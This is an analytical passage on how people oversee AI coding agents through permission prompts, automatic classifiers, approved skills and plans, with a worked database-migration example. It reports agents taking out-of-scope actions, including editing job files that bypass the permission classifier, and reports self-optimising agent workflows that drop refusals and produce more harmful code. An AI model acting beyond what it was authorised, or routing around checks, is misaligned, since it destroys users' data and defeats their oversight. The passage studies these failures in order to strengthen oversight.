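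Records from real use fit the experiment's results. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. At a 97% approval rate, a reviewer of the database move would refuse about seven of the 240 commands. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users also avoid prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

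Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people's actual projects, but the users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

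### Why reviewers stop reading

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem among people who supervise automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She noted that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

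Clicking "approve" is a lot like keeping that log. Permission prompts appear every few seconds, unlike events on a quiet display, but the actions are nearly always fine, and approving them takes no thought.

Bainbridge also worried that operators, who learn how a plant behaves by running it, lose their manual skill and knowledge once a machine takes over. They are still expected to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person called to an emergency does not have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

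Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The loop is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure whether it occurs. Their evidence that AI use erodes skill is also early and includes many self-reports.

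Both works propose remedies. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events and a second set to show when the first had failed. She also recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. If a shutdown would cause little loss, she thought the system should shut itself down without waiting for a person.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six groups. Some change how reviewers make each decision, for example by having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Others reduce the number of decisions, by stating in advance what the agent may do alone or by presenting related actions together. In the database move, a reviewer could see the 144 backup commands as one batch. The remaining groups cover measuring reviewers' attention, training reviewers, giving them breaks and rotations,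 and designing their jobs so that whoever approves the work doesn't gain from approving it.

They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. This conflicts with Bainbridge's warning against artificially raising a system's failure rate, which she thought would make operators stop trusting the system. Planting errors might be compatible with her warning if the errors are rare and reviewers know that the employer plants them, but then reviewers may dismiss a real error as a test.

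Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to keep them alert. Prompting users less often avoids some of that conflict, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired reviewer too often can itself make an agent less safe.

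### Requests that don't state their limits

Auto mode did well on plainly dangerous commands but far worse when a command was right for one target and wrong for a similar one. Ji, Li and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested an early version in April 2026 (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote a set of 128 requests, called AmPermBench, that varied in how clearly they identified what the agent should change. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also holds other people's jobs with similar names.

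The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things outside what the benchmark's answer key allowed. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 (81.0%). When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode didn't check edits inside the project, so all 51 out-of-scope edits went through without reaching the classifier. The classifier examined the other 91 out-of-scope actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%), and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

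Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They tested one model in simulated environments and used another to judge which actions were out of scope. The second model agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled cases. The study had no human reviewers for comparison. A person who had made the request and read the prompt would at least know which jobs were theirs.

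Newer checks have the same weakness. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the 128 requests through later versions of three products. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Code missed far fewer out-of-scope actions with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give second-stage verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

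The researchers found a simpler cause. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated, such as a rule that only the user's own files were in scope. The researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
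|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sample for Claude Code contained only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its decisions varied between runs, which is why 67% differs from the 54% in the first test. The improvement is still large and appears in both kinds of error. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

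These results weaken AmPermBench's criticism but don't remove it. Many of the "misses" broke rules the checks hadn't been given. But Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should still have blocked many of these actions. Stating the scope didn't fix everything either. In one run, Codex's check approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, mostly citing their limited impact.

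Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Users who write their own will forget things. The company that asks an agent to move its customer database may not remember that another team keeps reports on the old server. "Delete only the 24 customer tables" would protect the reports, but only if someone thinks to write it.

### Harmless commands in the wrong order

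Even a reviewer who reads everything and knows the scope can miss an error in the sequence of commands. Suppose customers are placing orders when the agent starts to move the database. The safe sequence is to pause new orders, copy the tables, and then point the applications at the new server. The agent instead copies the tables before pausing orders. Any order placed during the copying exists only on the old server, and the final wipe destroys it.

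No single prompt contains this mistake. Copying the tables is what the company asked for, pausing orders is a sensible precaution, and the wipe targets the correct server. Running each command in a test copy first wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because each one does what it should. More generally, a series of steps can cause harm even if each step would be harmless on its own.

Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls, so it could in principle notice that the pause came too late. But its default rules describe kinds of dangerous action, such as mass deletion or sending private data outside the company, and a badly timed pause is neither. A person who looked at the order of the steps would be more likely to catch it than one who approved 240 commands.

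### People as authors of the rules

When software checks the actions, people decide what it should enforce. Claude Code's users can tell the classifier which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes how three companies do this. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole directories. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. Anthropic recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes to such systems. It also says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

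People still oversee the agent, but they now approve categories of action in advance and mostly don't see the individual actions. If they write a rule that is too strict, it interrupts the work and someone complains, but they don't notice one that is too loose until it lets through something harmful.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and hands the decision to the user, who may have been away for hours. Like Bainbridge's operators, the user then has to make a difficult judgement without knowing what has happened so far.

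Rules can also go out of date during a job. Suppose the company forbids deletions on its live server and identifies that server by name. Once the agent points the applications at the new server, the rule still covers only the old one. It would block the agent from wiping the old server, which the company wants wiped, and allow it to wipe the new one, destroying the company's data. Someone has to update the rule when the applications move, or read the last command themselves. They are much more likely to notice a wrong server name in that command if they haven't already approved 239 others.

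## Approving skills

Reading a skill once can replace many permission prompts. In the database move, a person who has approved the backup skill's forty lines of code has only 96 of the 240 commands left to check. The approval also covers the next job that needs backups. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to software libraries, which let a programmer use the solution to a subtask without caring how it works.

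Reuse also multiplies mistakes, because a bad line that a reviewer misses in a skill runs on every job, while a bad command runs only once. The backup skill has a line that allows ten minutes for each copy, and large tables take longer. When the time runs out, no copy exists, so counting the copy's rows returns nothing. The code reports a mismatch only if it has two numbers to compare, so it reports success. When the agent wrote the skill, it was working on a job with only small tables, but two of today's 24 are large. The agent loads the new server from the backups, so both tables will be missing there when it wipes the old server.

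### What an approval asserts

A reviewer who approves a command permits one act in one situation, but a reviewer who approves a skill is judging that it will behave acceptably in every state where it may start, including states nobody has seen yet, and that it will stop when it should. If the skill is defined as an option, the reviewer can separately check its initiation set (where it may start), its policy (how it acts) and its termination condition (when it stops).

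The initiation set determines how much the reviewer has to vouch for. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot's option for docking with its charger may start only when the charger is in sight, so its policy doesn't have to work anywhere else. The company could likewise restrict the backup skill to tables under ten gigabytes, which would make the claim much closer to true. A reviewer can read such a condition and then test it by trying to start the skill where the condition forbids it. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings, tries each new skill on queries outside its scope and rejects the skill if any of them triggers it.

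Learned initiation sets are harder to approve. The option-discovery method of Bagaria and colleagues lets an option start in any state where its estimated chance of reaching its subgoal, discounted for delay, is above a threshold. The set therefore contains states where the option will probably succeed, which may include states where it would do damage. The set also changes as training updates the estimate, so it may differ from the one a reviewer approved last week.

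How to check the policy depends on its form. A reviewer can read and run code, but can only run a neural network. If the skill is written in prose, the reviewer has to test it with the same language model that will follow it in deployment.

The termination condition is easy to overlook because "finished" sounds like "succeeded". Sutton and colleagues describe a robot arm controller that stops when the arm reaches its target or when something unexpected takes the arm outside the range where the controller works. They also allow options to time out. An option that has ended may therefore have reached its subgoal, failed or run out of time, and whoever called it needs to know which. The backup skill, however, returns "done" after a timeout. A tester could discover this by making the subgoal impossible, for instance by slowing the connection until no copy can finish, and checking what the skill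 returns.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a skill fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that 300 clean tests leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 tests without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 500 uses would produce about 5 failures on average, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. To keep the expected number of failures below one, the reviewer would need to show that the rate is below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 tests without a failure, or three for every use. Software can copy 1,500 test tables overnight, but testing a skill that wipes servers would take 1,500 disposable servers or realistic simulations of them.

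The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the skill's later use. Running the skill 300 times on the same 24 tables is little evidence of how it will handle a twenty-fifth. Even a proper random sample goes out of date when the states change. Suppose one in 1,000 tables on the company's earlier jobs was large, and testers drew their 300 tables from those jobs. There is a 74% chance that they drew no large tables, in which case the backup skill passes every test. On today's job it fails on two of the 24 tables, or 8%.

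Tests also catch only the failures they look for. If the testers had relied on the skill's own report, the skill would have passed on the large tables too. Reading the code is a better way to find this fault, because a reviewer who notices the ten-minute limit can write one test to see what happens to a slow copy.

### Sequences of approved skills

Approving skills one at a time doesn't cover their combinations. For example, a skill that deletes a table's previous backup after a new one has succeeded is a sensible way to save disk space. But if the backup skill has silently skipped a large table, the deletion skill then removes that table's only backup. A library of 40 approved skills allows 64,000 ordered sequences of three (40 × 40 × 40, counting those that repeat a skill), and testing each sequence 300 times would take 19.2 million runs.

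*Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a condition that makes the problem smaller, which is that a skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. A sequence of skills is sure to run only if every state the agent might be in when one skill ends lies inside the next skill's initiation set. For skills that meet the condition, it is enough to check this for pairs. Forty such skills have 1,600 ordered pairs, and checking them settles which sequences of any length are sure to run.

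The check would catch the deleted backup if the reviewer knew that the backup skill can end with no copy, because the deleting skill should start only when a complete new copy exists. A reviewer who trusts the name "back up a table and verify the copy" will write down the wrong end states, and the pair will pass. Konidaris notes that working out the end states exactly is intractable in general. For skills that change only part of the state, his shortcut assumes that everything else stays as it was, but a reviewer worried about side effects needs to find out whether it does.

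The condition also covers only whether the next skill can run, not whether anyone wants the result. "Export the customer table to a file" and "send a file to a supplier" satisfy it, but an agent that chains them could send the customer table to a supplier.

Agents can also turn a sequence of skills into a new skill. In Konidaris's example, a robot moves an apple between two boxes using five motor skills. Because one grasping step always follows another, the robot merges them. It keeps merging until it has a single skill, "swap-apple", and needs only two facts to describe the world. A reviewer at that level has almost nothing to read, and can't see how hard the gripper squeezes. Someone should approve a merged skill as a new one, even if each part already has approval.

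### Stopping a skill midway

A mistaken approval matters less if someone can stop the skill while it runs. The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues proves that their rule for ending options early never lowers value. As before, μ is the high-level policy and V(s) the value of choosing afresh in the current state s. Q(h, o) is the value of continuing with option o after h, the history since it started. Now define a second policy, μ′, which chooses options exactly as μ does but may end one early whenever Q(h, o) < V(s). The theorem states that

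V^μ′(s) ≥ V^μ(s) for every state s,

and that the inequality is strict wherever μ′ has some chance of leading to such an interruption.

The proof starts with the case where the agent can interrupt only one option and follows μ afterwards. Nothing changes on runs without an interruption. On runs with one, the agent replaces a continuation worth Q(h, o) with a fresh choice that has a higher value, V(s). Interrupting one option is therefore at least as good as never interrupting, and repeating the argument for each later option gives the result.

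Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from interruption with an agent that crosses an open space using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for one landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent always reaches one landmark before heading for the next, and 474 if it can switch early and cut corners. The best possible route takes 425. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended interruption to agents that maximize average reward instead of a discounted sum.

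The theorem implies that finishing a skill has no value in itself. Designers can let an agent stop a skill between any two primitive actions without making it worse at its task, provided it stops only when switching is worth more than continuing. This doesn't mean that a person improves matters by stopping a skill, because the theorem uses the agent's values, calculated correctly for the agent's reward. Suppose that reward counts copied rows, so that continuing a backup is worth 10 and switching is worth 8. A supervisor sees customers' records crossing an unencrypted connection and stops the skill. Stopping is worth 2 less by the agent's measure, but it is still the right decision. The case for people's right to stop a skill has to rest on what they know and on their authority over the data.

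V(s) is also based on the assumption that the agent has something sensible to do next. If a supervisor halts the agent halfway through pointing the applications at the new server, half of them will write orders to the old server and half to the new one. It would be better to finish the step or undo it. The approved skills may not help, because nobody tested them from a half-finished state. When reviewers approve a skill, they should therefore also establish where it can safely stop and how to undo a partial run. The backup skill, for example, can safely stop between tables, but stopping in the middle of one may leave a partial file that looks like a backup.

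### Human judgement while skills form

Reviewers usually see a skill only once it exists. Some researchers instead use human judgement during skill discovery, so that agents form fewer bad skills in the first place. In Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, a person compares two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that predicts these choices, and the agent trains on

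r = α · (preference reward) + (diversity reward)

This diversity reward, unlike DIAYN's, also favours skills that cover more distance. A higher α makes the skills better behaved but less varied. In one version, the agent learns skills for a range of α values, so users can choose the balance after training.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the method in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. A controller with no information about the hazards then used the finished skills to reach random goals. It reached 98.5% of the goals with an average hazard cost of 6.7 when using guided skills, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 when using unguided skills. Guidance thus reduced the hazard cost by almost half and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. An alternative that prioritized the preferences over variety reduced the hazard cost to 3.9 but reached only 68.9% of the goals.

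The group's previous method applied preferences only to where a skill ended up, and its agents reached the preferred places by undesirable routes. A reviewer who approves a skill by looking only at its results makes the same mistake.

In most of these experiments, a formula made the comparisons instead of a person. When it made only 40, the guided skills were no better aligned than unguided ones. The researchers also made 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took only an hour and produced similar results, but they had designed the task.

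Comparisons work poorly when an agent should learn many kinds of behaviour, because it makes little sense to ask whether a good jump is better than a good run. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask people to label each clip with a type of behaviour, or as irrelevant. They prove that the chance of learning something about a relevant type from one comparison is inversely proportional to the number of types, while the chance from one label doesn't shrink as types are added. In navigation tests with 2 to 16 types, comparisons began to miss some types once there were four, while labels still covered them fairly evenly.

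Training reserves an equal share of the skills for each type, so a reviewer gets skills sorted under names that a person chose, which are clearly better than names like "skill 7". The researchers again gave the human labels themselves, 400 of them in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, although the resulting skills looked similar. That is a lot for people who knew the task well, and it makes the simulated results less reassuring.

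*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) replaces repeated feedback with eight videos, four of desired behaviour and four of undesired. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart, and its output multiplies the diversity reward, so undesired behaviour earns little reward however novel it is. With this guidance, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. Without it, the robot mostly learned to roll.

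But the examples don't fully determine what the classifier learns. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, tested the same method on a simulated cheetah that was supposed to run without flipping over. The cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes, compared with over 70% without guidance. The classifier had learned to use the colour of the ground. The exact figure may depend on the set-up, since Kim and colleagues had reported success at avoiding flips with the cheetah, and Yang and colleagues were proposing a rival method. But the failure is plausible with only eight videos, and a person who approved those videos would have had no reason to suspect it.

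The rival method uses a general-purpose AI model to judge the states. When the state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short scoring function that a reviewer can read and correct, such as one that returns 1 unless the cheetah has tipped by more than 90 degrees. When the state is an image, a model that matches pictures to text decides whether it looks more like "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". Among the methods whose agents learned to cover much ground, this one produced the least flipping. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it scores one state at a time and so may miss problems in how a behaviour unfolds. For example, it would be of little use against a skill that deletes the old backup before making the new one.

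### Skills that agents write for themselves

A language-model agent may write a skill after a single success, which is weak evidence that the skill is good. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which self-written skills lowered performance by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with having no skills, and only one of five configurations improved. They contrast this with systems such as Voyager, where the software could automatically check whether a skill worked.

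*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured safety instead. It used 25 test cases, each aimed at a different type of security flaw, and gave agents two tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a chance to write a reusable tool. The second was similar, but a flaw would matter, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a path designed to overwrite system files. A language model then judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

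Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for the best model to 76% for the worst. In 34.5% of cases, the tool had a flaw. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. Reading the tool's code could at best have caught the first kind of failure, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases.

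The test cases targeted known weaknesses, so 65.5% doesn't estimate how often self-written skills cause trouble in ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The main results also lack a comparison with agents that did the second task without a stored tool, and those agents might have made the same mistakes.

One of the paper's examples shows how a skill can be safe in the setting it was written for and harmful in another. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data by searching for a fixed list of types, including names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool missed ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The code hadn't changed, but the agent had started it in a state its list didn't cover.

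Workflows that agents optimize for themselves can have worse effects that are harder to see. Shao and colleagues let a system spend 20 rounds improving its procedure for writing code, with success on programming problems as the only measure. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Any reviewer would probably approve the final workflow, which simply generated three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. Telling that step to pay attention to safety reduced the share of requests that produced harmful code only to 77.5%.

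Later work has looked more closely at learning from ordinary success. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent writes a skill after succeeding at one task, then reuses it on a later task where the skill may be unsafe. Earlier research on skill security had mostly tested whether filters caught planted malicious skill files. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents gather experience on harmless web and household tasks, and measures how often they carry out harmful requests before and after, which separates the effect of experience from the model's original weaknesses.

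### Approval after a change

An approval applies to the version of a skill that the reviewer saw. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and found that most revisions changed a rule or a procedure, so reviewers can't assume a revision is trivial. People and agents who revised a skill were also more likely than usual to change the surrounding program's settings and instructions in the same update. Reviewers therefore also need a record of those settings and instructions, and of which model runs the skill.

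Version numbers alone are a poor guide to whether a skill has changed. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of online marketplaces for skills, found 969 skills still on their first version and one on its seventy-second. Some of the long histories consisted of repeated releases with no real changes. A *content hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is more reliable because in practice it changes whenever the file does.

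*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) builds a strict rule on such hashes. Once an agent has loaded a skill, it can't edit that skill during the session without a person's approval. The system logs every attempt, including the hashes before and after and the person's decision. If the person agrees, the result counts as a new skill, which has to pass verification again before the next session. Without these checks, an agent could load an approved skill, rewrite it and carry on under the old approval. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) compared several agent frameworks and found the clearest differences in how they gather evidence about skills, verify them and accept changes. One of them, Hermes, can ask for approval whenever the agent writes to a skill, but users have to switch this on.

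Approval fatigue returns if a person must read every revision, so some systems screen revisions with tests first. *FINSKILLOPS* keeps a protected set of high-risk cases and questions that the system already answers correctly, and rejects a revision if even one correct answer becomes wrong. *Skill-V* (2026) treats each skill as a versioned contract that new experience can prove wrong. It argues that most libraries respond to failure by adding skills and seldom question the ones they have. Under such a contract, the first large table without a copy would count against the backup skill, as long as something other than the skill checks for the copy.

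Automatic tests can drift along with the skills they check. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record of updates can miss a decline in safety if the criterion for accepting updates has also changed. It also warns against treating evidence of greater capability as evidence of safety. People should therefore approve changes to the tests separately, and an agent that revises its own skills shouldn't be able to edit the tests. *Dynamic Agent Skills* recommends logging each time a system adds, refines, merges, splits or removes a skill, and checking at the moment of use whether the skill suits the current request.

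Shao and colleagues propose a similar check, in which software scans each new tool for flaws and a language model reassesses it whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. They didn't test the proposal, but it addresses the 31% of cases in which an agent used a secure tool unsafely. In the database move, the model would need information showing that the skill stops copying after ten minutes and that two of the tables are large.

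Suppose it does notice, and the agent repairs the skill by removing the time limit. The repaired skill copies the large tables and passes all the old tests. But if the connection hangs, the skill now waits forever, because the repair changed its termination condition. The code also still contains the comparison that passes when a copy is missing.

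## Approving plans

A bad plan can lose the company's data even if the agent's backup skill is perfect. Suppose the agent adds a sixth line to its plan for the database move, "compare the new copy with the old database", but puts it after "wipe the old server". When the agent reaches that line, it has nothing left to compare the copy with. Anyone who reads the six lines in order can see the problem, but someone who checks commands one at a time will probably miss it, because the wipe command names the right server and the comparison is a sensible thing to run.

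The faulty backup skill is the opposite case. In the plan it appears only as "back up the tables", which is what a careful plan should contain, so a reviewer has no reason to object.

### Propose, edit, carry out, replan

In a *plan-then-execute* system, the agent writes a plan for the whole task and waits for a person to accept it before acting. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files in this way:

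1. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear. It then proposes a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the helper program that will do the work.
2. The user edits the steps directly, asks for changes in a message, or accepts the plan. If the user changes anything, the agent writes a new version for review.
3. Once the user accepts, the agent works through the steps. Each time round, it judges whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works.
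4. If the plan no longer works, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

The user can also pause the agent at any point or take over its browser. Even after the user accepts the plan, the system still asks for approval before taking actions it considers irreversible or harmful.

### When people edit plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's involvement improves the plan or the result. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and three as safer (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

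Before the agent started, some participants could add, delete, reword or split steps in its plan, while the others had to accept it as written. Nobody could change the plan after that. Some participants in each group could also correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan, which made four groups in all.

| | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
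| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Well-placed trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Well-placed trust in the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

The researchers counted trust in a plan as well placed if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality score or distrusted one with a lower score. They judged trust in results the same way, leaving out cases where editing had made the plan worse. Editing lowered plan quality by a small but statistically significant amount. The overall differences in correct results and well-placed trust were not significant.

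Involvement also had drawbacks. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. Both kinds of involvement lowered people's confidence in the stage they had worked on. The group that did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for forty minutes instead of the expected thirty.

Three of the six original plans deserved the top score, so a participant who trusted every plan would have scored 50%. The task-by-task figures imply that participants in the two groups that couldn't edit trusted good and flawed plans equally often, about 87% of the time.

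He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. Each was neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. The flaws were also hard to see without thinking about how the agent would carry out each step. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both under one main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions". But the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, but only 10% to 13% of the participants who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who couldn't.

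Editing sometimes made plans worse because the plans for the three safer tasks started with the top score, so changes could only maintain or lower it. In the alarm task, average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could edit only the plan, and correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Deleting a step also removed the details beneath it, which the agent needed to fill in its actions, so some of the decline probably came from people tidying up. Participants couldn't see which action each step would become, and the researchers suggest showing it beside the step.

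A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right 6% of the time with no human involvement, compared with 23% when people could correct its actions but not its plan. Across all tasks, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases that had a top-scoring plan.

Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo and would avoid many of these failures, and most current agents aren't limited to one action per step. The design also can't show whether people read plans more carefully when more is at stake, because every riskier task had a flawed plan and every safer one had a good plan. Participants stood to lose little more than a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. They trusted tidy but wrong plans as readily as right ones. Better models don't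 remove that problem, and they may make it worse by writing more convincing plans.

### What a rejected plan means

People who use agents for their own work push back on plans. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that people are thirteen times better at catching faults in plans.

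A plan covers a whole job and a permission request covers one action. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others. The chance that they refuse at least one of 16 requests is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

A job with 16 requests would therefore have at least one refused about as often as a plan is refused. Real refusals aren't independent, but the gap in refusal rates per decision could still disappear when measured per job. People also choose when to ask for a plan, probably more often for work they are unsure about.

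A rejection may also express a preference. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many of the rejected plans contained a fault. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use their prototype, participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their preferences. These edits were useful because the agent couldn't have known the preferences, but they didn't mean the original plan was faulty.

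In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what reviewers asked for. Sixteen developers each reviewed plans for two new features of a bookmark manager that none of them knew. They used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature and the researchers' own tool, Waypoint, for the other. Waypoint shows the assumptions behind a plan and the evidence for each, and lets reviewers comment on particular lines or add tests that the finished work must pass.

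| What the developer's comment did | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrected or added required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Constrained how the agent would build it | 7 | 6 |
| Asked for an explanation or more detail | 14 | 25 |
| Asked for a change in presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Steered the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 0 | 8 |

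In ordinary plan mode, only 7 of the 54 comments (13%) corrected or added something the software had to do, and some of those were probably preferences too. Another 20 were about presentation or running the session. Developers who know their own code would presumably find more faults. But if everyday rejections resemble these comments, much of the 39% is ordinary negotiation over the work.

Waypoint got more comments about behaviour and testing, but reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average, up from 8.2. Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes. They did no better on a three-question quiz about the program and the plan, so they may have gained confidence without gaining much understanding. However, such a short quiz might miss a small improvement.

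Showing a plan's assumptions could help a reviewer catch the faulty backup skill. If the plan's second line read "back up the tables (assumes every backup is complete; evidence: the skill's own report)", a reviewer might ask for an independent check without reading any code. But the agent would have to recognise that it was making the assumption. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues in an interview about an agent that had missed a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. The restriction made the agent's plan impossible.

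People may also approve plans without reviewing them carefully. Of the ten practitioners interviewed, six said they skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often did so because they could undo the work or intended to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code that can be restored from an earlier version, but not for a plan whose last step is to wipe a server.

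### When the agent can't carry out an approved plan

A person who approves a plan expects the agent to be able to follow it. In classical planning, a hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if every plan at a higher level can be carried out at the level below without changing the higher-level plan. Konidaris, who takes the term from Bacchus and Yang (1991), points out that hierarchies built from options have this property. Each option comes with its own policy, so the agent doesn't have to search for a way to carry it out.

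A line in a language-model agent's plan is a sentence with no policy for carrying it out. The agent writes "load the tables" before it knows whether the new server has room for them. If the server doesn't have room, the agent has to change the plan while running.

Even a plan that the agent can carry out may not give people what they want. Konidaris states when it will. Let B be the set of states in which the job might really start, and G the set of end states the person would accept. The plan describes its start as b and its goal as g, and [b] and [g] are the sets of all detailed states that fit those descriptions. If the plan leads from every state in [b] to some state in [g], it does the job provided that

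B ⊆ [b] and [g] ⊆ G

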